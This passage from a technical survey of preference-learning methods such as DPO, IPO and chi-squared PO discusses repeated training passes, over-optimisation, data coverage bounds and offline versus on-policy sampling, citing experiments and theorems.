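Three passes gave better accuracy than one at the lower learning rate, but worse accuracy at the higher rate. The differences are small, though. When Lin and colleagues repeated their chosen DPO setup with three random seeds, the standard deviation was 0.7 percentage points.

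The accuracy of a separate reward model in the same sweep also changed little. In the second pass, it fell from 80.8% to 80.0% at the highest learning rate and rose from 81.1% to 81.2% at the lowest.

For their main experiments, Lin and colleagues chose two passes over the training data for DPO and one for the separate reward model. DPO's implied rewards were on average 3% less accurate than the separate model's on datasets unlike the training data. They attribute this to DPO's weaker generalisation, but DPO also made an extra pass, so repetition could have contributed.

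In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 and the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia for five passes on HH-RLHF, with three seeds each. Most runs reached their lowest validation loss at the end of the first pass. After that, validation loss rose while training loss kept falling.

Chen and colleagues also measured ranking accuracy, which is how often the policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. A positive margin means only that the policy favours the preferred response more than the reference policy does, so if the reference policy ranked a pair wrongly, the margin can become positive while the ranking stays wrong. At the point of lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs the reference policy had ranked wrongly. Ranking accuracy on the training pairs improved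 substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

To correct a ranking, DPO has to overcome the reference policy's initial preference. If the reference policy makes the rejected response $e^c$ times as likely as the preferred one, the ranking becomes correct only when the margin reaches $\beta c$. In one training pair, a user ends a conversation about choosing a VPN service. The preferred reply is a long paragraph of advice, and the rejected reply is "You're welcome." Here $c$ is 457.6, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin would have to reach about 46, where the loss is around $10^{-20}$. Pythia's best checkpoints had an average loss of 3.05 on this pair, so training had moved the policy in the wrong direction.

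A wrong ranking of this kind doesn't necessarily mean the policy would give the worse reply. A paragraph of advice can be worded in so many ways that any exact wording is very unlikely, even if the policy nearly always gives advice. Chen and colleagues' results show that the DPO loss can fall a long way without changing which of two stored responses is more likely, but they don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality.

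### Epochs that generate new data

Researchers sometimes use "epoch" for a round of training that includes generating new data. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, trained models to be less quick to side with users who describe a personal conflict. Each epoch of their method, PlurPO, has the following stages:

1. A frozen copy of the model lists the people whom the user's situation affects.
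2. The model in training writes several candidate replies.
3. The frozen copy predicts whether each of those people, and the user, would accept each reply.
4. The software pairs replies that everyone would accept with replies that someone would reject.
5. The model trains on these pairs with a variant of DPO.

In tests of PlurPO, the rate at which models endorsed statements of intent to cause harm fell from 34.4% to 3.4%. But each epoch of PlurPO uses new responses and labels, so the method is closer to iterative DPO than to repeated passes over the same data. Its success therefore isn't evidence that repeating fixed pairs is safe.

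The DPO experiments above that vary the number of passes over fixed pairs used models released by early 2024, with at most 7 billion parameters. Im and Li's more recent experiments with Llama-3.1-8B and the 2026 tests of P²O always used two passes, so they don't show the effect of a third. The older results may not hold for today's much larger models.

### Over-optimisation within the first pass

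Over-optimisation happens when training keeps improving the score it optimises but makes the policy worse at what the score is meant to measure. It can occur without overfitting, so the loss on new preference pairs may not show it.

Chen and colleagues observed this during a single pass of DPO on HH-RLHF with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia. At checkpoints, GPT-4 compared the policy's responses to 500 prompts with those of the reference policy. At first, the policy's win rate and ranking accuracy rose together. Later, the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. The loss on test pairs was also still falling, so a developer who watched only that loss would have seen no reason to stop.

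The test loss can fail to reflect the decline because other models wrote the responses in the test pairs. As the policy moves away from the reference policy, its own responses may become very different from those in the test pairs. Chen and colleagues speculate that pushing the margins too far damages the general writing ability the model gained in pretraining.

Researchers also trained nine versions of the model for five passes each, varying how strongly the reference policy affected the loss. When its influence was at least 1.25 times that in ordinary DPO, versions with higher ranking accuracy also tended to have higher win rates. This suggests that a stronger tie to the reference policy can keep ranking accuracy and win rate from diverging, even over several passes.

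In separate work from 2024, Rafailov and other co-authors also found that quality peaked within the first pass in some runs.

Performance can also decline as new pairs are added. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with DPO on between 1,000 and 12,000 pairs and used GPT-4o to compare its responses with those of the supervised model. The win rate fell as the UltraFeedback dataset grew, whereas with more Orca data it rose and then levelled off at around 60%.

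Just and colleagues suggest that DPO overfitted and learned to favour long responses. In UltraFeedback, the preferred responses are longer on average than the rejected ones (1,305 characters against 1,124), while in Orca they are shorter. But the trained models' outputs had almost the same average length, 2,066 for UltraFeedback and 2,021 for Orca, so length alone doesn't explain why the win rate fell on only one of the datasets.

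Over-optimisation can happen in a single pass, but training on the same preferences three times doesn't always cause it. Castricato and colleagues' policy avoided the forbidden topic most often after its third pass.

### Why the results differ

The amount of training in one pass depends on the size of the dataset. Three passes over Just and colleagues' largest dataset would use 36,000 pairs, less than a quarter of a single pass over Castricato and colleagues' data. The smaller run would make fewer updates, but each label would have more influence on the result, which raises the risk of overfitting to individual labeling mistakes. The effect of a pass also depends on the learning rate. In Lin and colleagues' sweep, three passes at the lower rate reached about the same accuracy as one pass at a rate five times as high.

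The strength of regularisation, $\beta$, affects how far the policy moves before the gradient from a pair becomes small. At a margin of 3, the weight on that gradient is about a tenth of its initial value. Reaching that margin requires a log-ratio gap of 6 with $\beta = 0.5$, 30 with $\beta = 0.1$ and 100 with $\beta = 0.03$. Castricato and colleagues used $\beta = 0.5$ and suspect that this is why the later passes achieved so little. The high value may also have made those passes safer.

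Label noise probably contributed to the differences too. Castricato and colleagues filtered out pairs in which the rewritten reply still mentioned the forbidden topic, so nearly all their labels should be correct, and repeating a correct label is less risky. Chen and colleagues used HH-RLHF, which has much noisier labels, and this fits the earlier rise in their validation loss. But the two experiments also used different models, tasks and settings, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of noise.

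Researchers also measured different things. Accuracy can stay constant while the loss gets much worse. Suppose a policy's margin has the right sign on 70% of held-out pairs and the wrong sign on the other 30%. If every margin has a size of 1, the average loss is 0.613. If further training triples every margin, accuracy is still 70%, but the loss rises to 0.949 because the wrong margins are now larger. Lin and colleagues' flat accuracies are therefore compatible with the rising losses that both Zhu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues found.

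Loss can also be a poor guide to the quality of generated responses. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate example answers for InstructGPT, a stage that did not use preferences, the validation loss began to rise after one pass. Human ratings kept improving with more passes, and OpenAI trained for 16. In Chen and colleagues' DPO run, the win rate instead began to fall while the loss was still improving. A developer deciding when to stop DPO therefore needs to compare generated responses at several checkpoints, including some from within the first pass.

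## What can no number of passes extract from a fixed dataset?

Repeated passes can't teach a policy about responses that are missing from the dataset. If the sampling policy almost never produces a certain response, the dataset has few or no labels for it, and more passes don't add any. Collecting more pairs from the same sampling policy helps, but slowly. Sampling from a policy that produces the response more often can be much faster, which gives on-policy training a provable advantage.

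### Coverage

Suppose the sampling policy answers a prompt with response A once in 1,000 tries and with response B the rest of the time. Of 10,000 pairs on this prompt, only about 20 compare A with B. If judges prefer A 70% of the time, the margin estimated from 20 labels is typically off by about 0.49. Making 50 passes over the dataset doesn't reduce this error, because every pass uses the same 20 labels.

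Reducing the typical error to 0.069 takes about 1,000 labels that compare A with B, which requires sampling about 500,000 pairs from this policy. A policy that generated A and B equally often would need about 2,000 pairs.

Most preference datasets contain only a pair or two for each prompt, so a response this rare is usually missing. In a dataset of 10,000 prompts with one pair per prompt, where each prompt has a good response that is sampled one time in 1,000, about 20 pairs would include one. A network may generalise from those 20 pairs to the other prompts, but they give it little to learn from.

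The usual measure of coverage compares a policy $\pi$ with the sampling policy $\mu$:

$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\right]$$

A low value means good coverage. It is 1 when the two policies are the same. In the example, it is about 1 for a policy that always answers B and 1,000 for a policy that always answers A.

### Covering one policy or all of them

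How well a dataset covers a policy depends on the policy. Suppose a sampling policy produces response A 60% of the time, B 39.9% and C 0.1%, and A is the best response. The coverage coefficient is 1.7 for a policy that always answers A and 1,000 for one that always answers C.

Poor coverage of C can matter even though C is a bad response, because one or two lucky labels can make a rarely compared response look like the best, as in the example behind iterative data smoothing. To rule this out with data alone, a developer needs enough pairs to judge every response the policy might adopt.

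*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) describes two kinds of guarantee. Under single-policy coverage, the number of pairs needed to match a good policy depends only on that policy's $C^{\pi}$. Under all-policy coverage, as in DPO's guarantees, it depends on the largest $C^{\pi}$ of any policy the model could represent. In the example, a $C^{\pi}$ of 1,000 instead of 1.7 requires about 600 times as many pairs for the same error.

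*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gave an early guarantee that an offline algorithm can compete with any target policy the data cover. This guarantee doesn't help when the data cover the good policy poorly.

### A lower bound for any number of passes

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove how much poor coverage costs an offline learner. They study log-linear policies of the form

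$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\theta^\top\phi(x,y)}$$

where $\phi$ is a fixed list of features with length at most 1. Training starts from the reference policy, where $\theta = 0$. The target $\theta^*$ gives the exact solution of the reward-and-penalty objective, and error means the distance between the learned parameters and $\theta^*$. The analysis rests on four assumptions:

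- **Preferences.** Judges follow the Bradley-Terry model.
- **Realisability.** Some $\theta^*$ of length at most $R$ represents the target policy exactly.
- **Variety.** The target policy's own responses vary in every direction of the feature space.
- **Growth of coverage.** Coverage worsens in a regular way as a policy moves away from the target. This condition is mild, because a cruder upper bound on coverage can replace any that violates it.

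Their coverage coefficient compares how much the features vary under the target policy and the sampling policy. If the target policy gives A and B equally often and the sampling policy gives A once in 1,000 tries, the variances are 0.25 and about 0.001, so the coefficient is about 250. Let $C(r)$ be the largest coefficient for any sampling policy whose parameters lie within distance $r$ of the target's. It equals 1 at $r = 0$ and can be as large as $e^{2r}$.

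For the lower bound, Kim and colleagues construct a problem with one prompt and $d$ possible responses. Several candidate targets spread their probability almost evenly, while the starting policy makes at least one response very rare. Pairs from the starting policy then contain too little information to tell the candidates apart. Given $n$ such pairs, every method has an error on at least one candidate of at least about

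$$\sqrt{\frac{C(R)}{n}}$$

ignoring constants and the number of features. The bound covers every estimator, meaning every rule that turns the dataset into a policy. "Run DPO for one pass" is such a rule, and so is "run DPO for 300 passes, then stop at the best checkpoint". A different loss or optimiser only gives another rule, so none of these choices can escape the bound.

The bound also applies when new pairs are streamed from the fixed starting policy, because the learner still has $n$ independent pairs from the same source. A dataset generated by a different model would have its own coverage coefficient, which could be better or worse.

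This is a worst-case result, so an ordinary dataset may be easier to learn from than the one in the proof. It is compatible with the maximum-likelihood bound on reward models, because that bound limits the error on the stored pairs but not on responses that rarely appear in them.

### How on-policy DPO improves its own data

For the online case, Kim and colleagues analyse a simple form of iterative DPO. In each round, the current policy generates two responses to each of $n$ prompts, and a judge labels the pairs. The next policy minimises the DPO loss on this batch, subject to the limit $R$ on the size of the parameters.

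The reference policy in the loss stays fixed at the starting policy, and each round uses only its own batch. Each update requires the exact minimum of the loss. For log-linear policies the loss is convex, so the learner can reach that minimum by making enough passes over the batch. Neither the online nor the offline learner therefore needs to limit how many times it reuses data. They differ in that the online learner changes its sampling policy between rounds.

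Even a rough first update moves the policy closer to the target, where coverage is better. The next batch is then more informative, which makes the next update more accurate. If $r_k$ is the distance from the target before a round and $\beta$ is about $1/R$, the distance afterwards satisfies

$$r_{k+1}^2 \approx \frac{R^2}{n}\,C(r_k)$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. The table follows this formula for a starting distance of 5 and batches of 2,500 pairs. It assumes that $C(r)$ grows exponentially from 1 at the target to 1,000 at the starting distance.

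| Round | Distance before | Coverage coefficient | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 79 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 3.4 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 1.3 | 0.11 |

By the last round, coverage is nearly perfect and the size of the batch sets the remaining error. The convergence theorem makes this general. If each batch has at least about $C(R)$ pairs, then with high probability the distance after $K$ rounds is at most about

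$$\max\left\{\frac{R}{\sqrt{n}},\; R\,\eta^{K}\right\}$$

where $\eta$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The second term shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Coverage affects how large a batch must be for learning to start, but it no longer multiplies the final error.

### Comparing the number of pairs

To reach an error of $\varepsilon$, the offline learner needs at least about $C(R)/\varepsilon^2$ pairs. The online learner needs about $\ln(R/\varepsilon)$ rounds, each with the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C(R)$ pairs. For a coverage coefficient $C(R)$ of 1,000, a radius $R$ of 5 and a target error $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the offline learner needs at least about 100,000 pairs, while the online learner needs about four rounds of 2,500 pairs each.

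| Coverage coefficient | Target error | Offline pairs | Online rounds and batch | Online pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 4,000 | 3 × 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 100,000 | 4 × 2,500 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 400,000 | 5 × 10,000 | 50,000 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 2,000 | 4 × 2,500 | 10,000 |

The advantage of sampling online depends on poor initial coverage and a demanding target. In the last row, the starting policy already covers the target well, and the theory does not guarantee a gain from sampling online.

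These figures omit constant factors, so they show how the two data requirements scale, but a developer couldn't use them to plan a training run. The proof's batch size includes a factor of $52e^4$, or about 2,800, before accounting for the number of features. With the constants included, the guaranteed advantage would appear only at much smaller errors, although on-policy DPO may need far fewer pairs than its upper bound.

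Kim and colleagues also show that equal batches use more pairs than necessary if coverage worsens quickly enough with distance. The first batch must be large because coverage is poor, and the last must be large because the final error depends on it, but the batches in between can be smaller. In the main example, this would reduce the total from 10,000 to roughly 3,500 pairs, again ignoring constants.

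### Designing the data in advance

An offline dataset doesn't have to come from the starting policy, and a developer who can choose which responses to compare can avoid much of the problem. Kim and colleagues propose a method that needs only two rounds. In each round, half of the pairs come from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution that the developer computes before training.

The fixed distribution comes from G-optimal design, a statistical technique for choosing experiments to make the least certain prediction as accurate as possible. For each prompt, the developer first finds a distribution over responses that spreads the comparisons across the feature space. The developer then uses the same technique to set how often each prompt appears. This half of the data ensures that the new policy covers the target well after the first round, and the second round uses that policy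 to get an accurate estimate.

The required batch is about $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ pairs, where $d$ is the number of features, $R$ is the radius and $\varepsilon$ is the error. It doesn't depend on the coverage coefficient. With 10 features, a radius of 5 and an error of 0.1, each round needs about 25,000 pairs. This is more than on-policy DPO needs in the main example, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the error here is an average over the target policy's responses.

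The design would be hard to use with a language model. Computing it requires a separate calculation over all possible responses for every prompt. With the 4,096 features of Llama-3-8B, the formula gives about 10 million pairs per round for an error of 0.1, but the theorem covers only errors below about $1/d$. The paper's language-model experiments test on-policy sampling, not this design.

### Fresh responses or more labels?

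In one of those experiments, Kim and colleagues trained Pythia-1.4B to summarise Reddit posts, with a larger reward model as the judge. For on-policy training, they generated and labelled new responses before each of five rounds. For off-policy training, they made five passes over the data from the first round. GPT-5-mini then compared the summaries with those of the starting model. Averaged over five runs, the on-policy model improved substantially, while the off-policy model levelled off early and got worse after the first pass.

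This comparison uses the same judge and initial data, but the on-policy run had five times as many labelled pairs. Its advantage could come from better coverage, the extra labels or both. Isolating coverage would require giving the off-policy run new pairs in every round, all sampled from the starting policy.

Shi, Zhou and Du (2025) come close to supplying that control in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*. All their methods generate new responses in each of three rounds, but what they call vanilla DPO samples both responses from the reference policy. Its final win rate against the reference policy was 73.3% on prompts from Safe-RLHF, a safety dataset, compared with 78.3% for on-policy DPO. On a second set of prompts, the figures were 79.0% and 83.5%. The sampling policy therefore seems to matter even when both methods get new labels. But the reward model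 that labelled the pairs also scored the results, so the win rates may partly reflect its errors.

Kim and colleagues ran another comparison with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The length-adjusted win rate was 32.0% before training. It rose to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% after successive on-policy rounds, and to 41.3% after three off-policy passes. With both methods, scores on general benchmarks stayed about the same or rose slightly. Several passes over fixed data were still useful here, since they produced a better model than the first on-policy round did.

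Refreshing the responses can also go wrong if the reference policy is also updated each round. REBEL, an earlier method, fits the policy to differences in reward and penalises divergence from the previous round's policy, so in theory each round applies the full effect of the reward again. With two responses that start out equally likely, a reward gap of 0.847 and $\beta = 1$, the better response should have a probability of 70%, but after five rounds it would have 98.6%. In the Llama experiment, REBEL's win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A version that subtracts the reward already learned kept improving and reached 44.1%.

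### Pessimism

Better offline methods can't recover information missing from the dataset, but they can stop a policy from exploiting the gaps. Huang and colleagues conclude that over-optimisation happens mainly because existing algorithms use the data badly, rather than because the data contain too little information. Their reason is that a method can match any policy the data cover if it avoids policies the data don't cover.

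Pessimism is the usual way to do this. The learner judges each response by a low estimate of its reward, and the less data it has on a response, the lower the estimate. A rare response with two lucky labels then scores lower than a common one with many good labels.

Huang and colleagues show that the KL penalty, which should have a similar effect, is too weak because it grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio between the policy and the reference policy. Their method, χPO, adds a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the ratio itself. If the reference policy generated the dataset, the average ratio equals the coverage coefficient $C^{\pi}$, so the added penalty is larger for policies that the data cover badly.

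The change to DPO takes one line of code. Let $z$ be the ratio $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. DPO computes its margin from $\beta\log z$ for each response, whereas χPO uses

$$\beta\,(z + \log z)$$

and clips the resulting margin to a fixed range. Consider again a response that the reference policy gives once in 1,000 tries, with $\beta = 0.1$. In DPO, an estimated reward advantage of 0.69 is enough to raise its probability to 50%. In χPO, the advantage would have to be about 51.

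The protection also limits χPO when the rare response really is better. With a reward gap of 3, judges would prefer that response 95% of the time. With unlimited data and the same $\beta$, DPO would give it almost every time, but χPO would raise its probability only to 2.8%. A smaller $\beta$ would allow a larger increase, but χPO would then rely more on the labels.

For any comparison policy $\pi$, the expected reward that χPO loses is at most of order

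$$V e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $V$ limits the size of the implied reward gaps, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model can represent and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. Only single-policy coverage appears in it. But the bound requires a value of $\beta$ suited to the comparison policy's coverage, which the developer usually doesn't know. Without that knowledge, $C^{\pi}$ moves outside the square root. The proof also relies on the Bradley-Terry model, and for general preferences Huang and colleagues prove that no method can achieve a guarantee based on single-policy coverage.

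Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the DPO loss is a simpler form of pessimism. The existing guarantees for this method assume that the set of possible policies is convex. Language models do not satisfy this assumption, and Huang and colleagues show that the guarantees can fail without it.

### An ensemble for data from unknown models

χPO's guarantee assumes that the reference policy wrote the responses. This is false for popular datasets such as UltraFeedback, whose responses come from a mixture of models that includes GPT-4. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, propose a method called PEPO for this situation:

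1. Split the preference pairs into several separate subsets.
2. Train one version of the policy on each subset, using small add-on modules and a more cautious form of the DPO loss.
3. When generating, score each response by the lowest probability that any version gives it, after an adjustment that makes the versions comparable.
4. Sample responses in proportion to these scores.

This is pessimistic because each version trains on a separate subset. A single label that favours a rare response by chance can inflate that response's probability only in the version trained on it. Nothing in the other subsets supports raising the probability, so its lowest value across versions stays small. A response with many favourable labels is likely to gain support in every subset.

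Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO needs only single-policy coverage and no knowledge of the sampling policy. However, the proof treats every prompt and response as a separate entry in a table, and the error bound grows in proportion to the number of possible responses. The recommended number of versions grows with the logarithm of that number. With 10,000 prompts and $10^{510}$ possible 100-token responses, the formula gives more than 8,000 versions. The experiments used two or three, so the theorem explains the idea behind PEPO but doesn't apply to those experiments.

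Newer evidence on repeated passes comes from experiments by Barla and colleagues, who trained several models on UltraFeedback, including Llama-3.1-8B and the 34-billion-parameter Yi-34B. With DPO, the win rate against the starting model rose for the first few passes and then fell sharply. Stopping at the lowest validation loss didn't select the best checkpoint. With enough versions, PEPO's win rate rose and then stayed level. The table compares methods at their best pass.

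| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

PEPO takes longer to generate text because several versions must evaluate each response. Too many versions also reduced performance on the two 7-billion-parameter models, since each version had fewer pairs to learn from.

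### What offline methods can attain

An offline method may be unable to reach the best policy overall. When preferences don't follow a single score, a natural goal is the Nash equilibrium that online IPO aims for. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) cites an earlier proof that minimising a DPO-style loss on fixed data can't reach this equilibrium in general.

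They therefore measure offline methods against a weaker benchmark, the policy whose margin, averaged over judges, is the best possible on every comparison at once. They assume that the model can represent such a policy. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, DPO's benchmark is the usual solution of the reward-and-penalty objective, so it is no weaker in that case.

Their main theorem bounds the KL divergence between the benchmark and the learned policy. The bound gets tighter as the loss approaches its minimum and as the data cover the benchmark better. It also depends on the curvature of the loss, which determines how far a policy can stray while its loss stays close to the minimum. IPO's squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, but DPO's logistic loss flattens as margins grow, so large errors in the margin can have almost no effect on the loss.

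Agarwal and colleagues tested this with a 770-million-parameter T5 model on Reddit summaries. Quality rose quickly at first with both losses. With DPO's logistic loss, it peaked after about 2,000 updates and then collapsed, while with IPO's squared loss it remained fairly stable. By the end of training, the average gap in log-ratios was 73 for DPO and 4.7 for IPO, and DPO's loss had almost no curvature left. This showed that IPO's finite target helped on a real language task, which Azar and colleagues' small examples couldn't establish. The stability came from limiting how far the policy moved on the evidence it had, since IPO didn't improve the dataset's coverage.

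### Responses that the starting policy almost never writes

On-policy sampling has a coverage problem of its own at the start. The convergence theorem requires a first batch of about $C(R)$ pairs, because the policy can't learn to prefer a response it never produces. If a good response has a probability of 1 in 1,000, a batch of 100 pairs will miss it 82% of the time. If its probability doesn't change, four such batches will all miss it 45% of the time.

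As the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ shrinks, the number of samples that plain on-policy sampling needs can grow exponentially in $1/\beta$, according to a result by Tengyang Xie and co-authors cited in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025). For rewards between 0 and 1, $e^{1/\beta}$ is about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 485 million at $\beta = 0.05$.

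Kim and colleagues, however, describe work by Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi that counts labels and generated responses separately. A learner that chooses carefully which responses to send to the judge can need far fewer labels, but coverage still sets a minimum on how many responses it must generate. To find a one-in-1,000 answer, a developer has to generate about 1,000 answers, even if a filter that takes little compute passes only a few of them to the judge.

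Some methods change the sampler to get more from each pair. Shi and colleagues note that the logistic loss gives a weak gradient on pairs with large margins, so their sampler chooses those pairs more often to compensate. With exact gradients and a separate parameter for each response, uniform sampling reduces the error in reward gaps to at most $0.588^T$ after $T$ updates, and their sampler to at most $0.611^{2^T-1}$. After five updates, these bounds are about 0.07 and 0.0000002.

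Exact gradients amount to unlimited data, so this result is about the speed of optimisation, not about finding rare responses. The practical version mixes pairs from the current policy with pairs from two blends of the current and reference policies. It raised the final win rate from 78.3% to 80.7% on Safe-RLHF and from 83.5% to 84.4% on the other prompts, though the second difference is within the variation between runs.

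Exploration bonuses target rare responses more directly by giving extra reward to those the policy has seldom tried. This optimism makes sense online because the judge will soon correct a mistaken guess, while an offline learner has no such check.

Li, Oh and Li prove that a common theoretical form of the bonus has no effect under a KL penalty. This bonus favors reward models that give the reward-and-penalty objective a higher best achievable value. Adding the same positive constant to every response's reward raises that value without changing any preferences or the resulting policy. Practical methods based on this theory can still work because their implementations depart from it. Li, Oh and Li propose an alternative that lowers the probability of responses the reference policy already gives often, leaving more probability for other responses.

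On general prompts, the best version improved only slightly on iterative DPO, raising the win rate from 78.4% to 81.0% with Mistral and from 73.1% to 75.0% with Llama. A test on mathematics showed more. Li, Oh and Li removed about 5,000 problems that Qwen2.5-7B could solve within two attempts and trained on the remaining 12,000. They measured how often the model solved a new problem at least once in 16 attempts.

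| Benchmark | DPO | Best result with a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 89.8% | 93.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 57.8% | 65.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 23.2% | 29.5% |

Each training pair still needed one correct and one wrong answer. A problem whose sampled answers are all wrong provides no pair, so the bonus can help only if the policy eventually samples a correct answer.

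## Is training online if the responses are new but the labels are not?

In the standard two-stage pipeline, developers fit a reward model once, to a fixed set of human labels, and then use it to score new responses that the policy generates throughout training. This is online by Guo and colleagues' definition, but the human judgements all predate the policy's training, as they do in offline DPO.

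This mixed method has usually beaten DPO trained on the same human labels. This seems to be partly because new responses, even unlabelled ones, help keep the policy close to the reference policy. A separate reward model may also learn more from the same labels than a policy does. But the policy can exploit the reward model's errors, and this risk grows as training continues.

### Why the two methods should agree

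Information theory gives a reason to expect no advantage from sampling new responses without new human labels. By the data-processing inequality, processing data can't add information about its source. A reward model is derived from the human labels and the pretrained network, which DPO also has access to, and sampling responses from the policy adds only randomness.

In the earlier example, eight of the ten stored labels favour A over B. A reward model fitted to these labels gives A a reward advantage of $\ln 4 = 1.386$, and the policy that maximises this reward minus the KL penalty has the same margin. DPO reaches that margin directly from the ten labels. Scoring a million new samples of A and B with the reward model would not change the margin.

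Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove a general version in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They show that fitting a reward model and training a policy against it gives the same result as DPO under three conditions: the reward model can represent exactly the same reward functions as the policy's log-probabilities can, the network can represent the best policies, and every optimisation reaches its exact optimum. Both methods then search the same set of reward functions for the one that makes the stored labels most probable, so they find the same one. Training against the reward model only converts that function into a policy. The result holds however well or badly the data cover the possible responses, so any real advantage of one method over the other must come from a condition that fails in practice.

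### A controlled comparison

Tang and colleagues tested whether the advantage is real by using the same IPO loss and starting data for both methods. An 11-billion-parameter model stood in for human judges and relabelled every pair in the dataset. The offline policy trained directly on those pairs. For the online policy, the researchers first fitted a 770-million-parameter preference model to the same pairs and used it to label the policy's new responses. The larger model then judged both policies.

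They compared the policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model, because a policy that moves further has more room to improve and to over-optimise. On all four tasks, the online policy reached a higher peak win rate, and it generally did better at the same KL divergence. The difference was largest for Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness data, and smaller for Anthropic's harmlessness data and Chatbot Arena. The researchers tried several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths for the offline policy but only one configuration for the online policy, so the tuning favoured the offline policy.

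They then tested five possible explanations. One was that the online policy's data covered more responses. The run on shuffled batches counts against this, except on Chatbot Arena. Those batches should have covered the final policy well, because the coverage coefficient is at most about 10 if the last tenth of them came from policies close to the final one. A learner that found the exact minimum of the loss might have done well with this data, so the problem may be the optimisation. Light shuffling did no harm, which suggests that the responses don't have to come from exactly the current policy.

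Better responses didn't close the gap either. Tang and colleagues built a dataset in which the finished online policy wrote both responses and the large model labelled them. An offline policy trained on this dataset barely improved on the starting model, even though the policy that wrote the responses was much stronger. Pairs helped more when at least one response came from the starting model, because such pairs are closer to on-policy at the start of training.

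The researchers also considered whether the preference model was just more accurate than the policy at identifying the preferred response. It was, with an accuracy of roughly 70% to 90% during training, while offline policies peaked at about 70% when the sign of the margin was used as their prediction. But among the offline runs, accuracy correlated little with response quality. Online policies wrote better responses but classified slightly less than 50% of the original pairs correctly. No policy, online or offline, ranked pairs of its own responses significantly better than chance.

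The Best-of-2 loss raises the probability of the preferred response and ignores the other one. With this loss, the online policy kept its advantage except on Chatbot Arena, but training on the shuffled online data now worked about as well as training online. The order of the data may therefore matter mainly for losses such as IPO that also lower a response's probability.

Tang and colleagues found that larger policies narrowed the gap only slowly. They tested policies of up to 11 billion parameters, so their results don't show whether the gap would close at the sizes developers use today.

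### What unlabelled responses add

The KL penalty is an average over the policy's own responses, but DPO applies it only through the log-ratios of stored responses. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can let the policy drift from the reference policy.

Suppose A and B are equally good, and the reference policy gives each of them half the time. A third response, C, has a reference probability of one in $10^{100}$, which is normal for a particular text of 100 tokens. No stored pair contains C. Suppose training then produces a policy that gives A and B 45% each and C 10%. The margin between A and B is still zero, as it should be, so the DPO loss doesn't change. But the KL divergence from the reference policy is now about 22.7, nearly all of it due to C. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty in the original objective would be 2.27.

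Someone who sampled from this policy would see C about once in ten responses and could compute its log-ratio. They would not need a judge, because the penalty depends only on the two policies' probabilities.

Song and colleagues turn this into a separation between the methods. They assume that the reference policy wrote the stored responses and that the learned reward is accurate on them, with a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$. The learned policy then falls short of the best achievable objective by at most about

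$$C_{\text{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon} \;\;\text{for DPO}, \qquad C_{\text{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon} \;\;\text{for the two-stage method}$$

Here $C_{\text{global}}$ is the largest ratio of any policy's probability for a response to the reference policy's, and $C_{\text{local}}$ is the largest ratio among policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. If a policy may put all its probability on any single response, $C_{\text{global}}$ exceeds $10^{510}$ for responses of 100 tokens. Song and colleagues also prove that DPO and IPO need global coverage. Without it, as when the reference policy gives response C zero probability, a policy can fit the stored data well and still have an infinitely bad objective value.

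The two-stage method needs only local coverage because its policy can't move too far. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, changing the policy can raise the average reward by at most $2R$. The reference policy pays no penalty, so the best policy can't pay more than it gains, and

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2R}{\beta}$$

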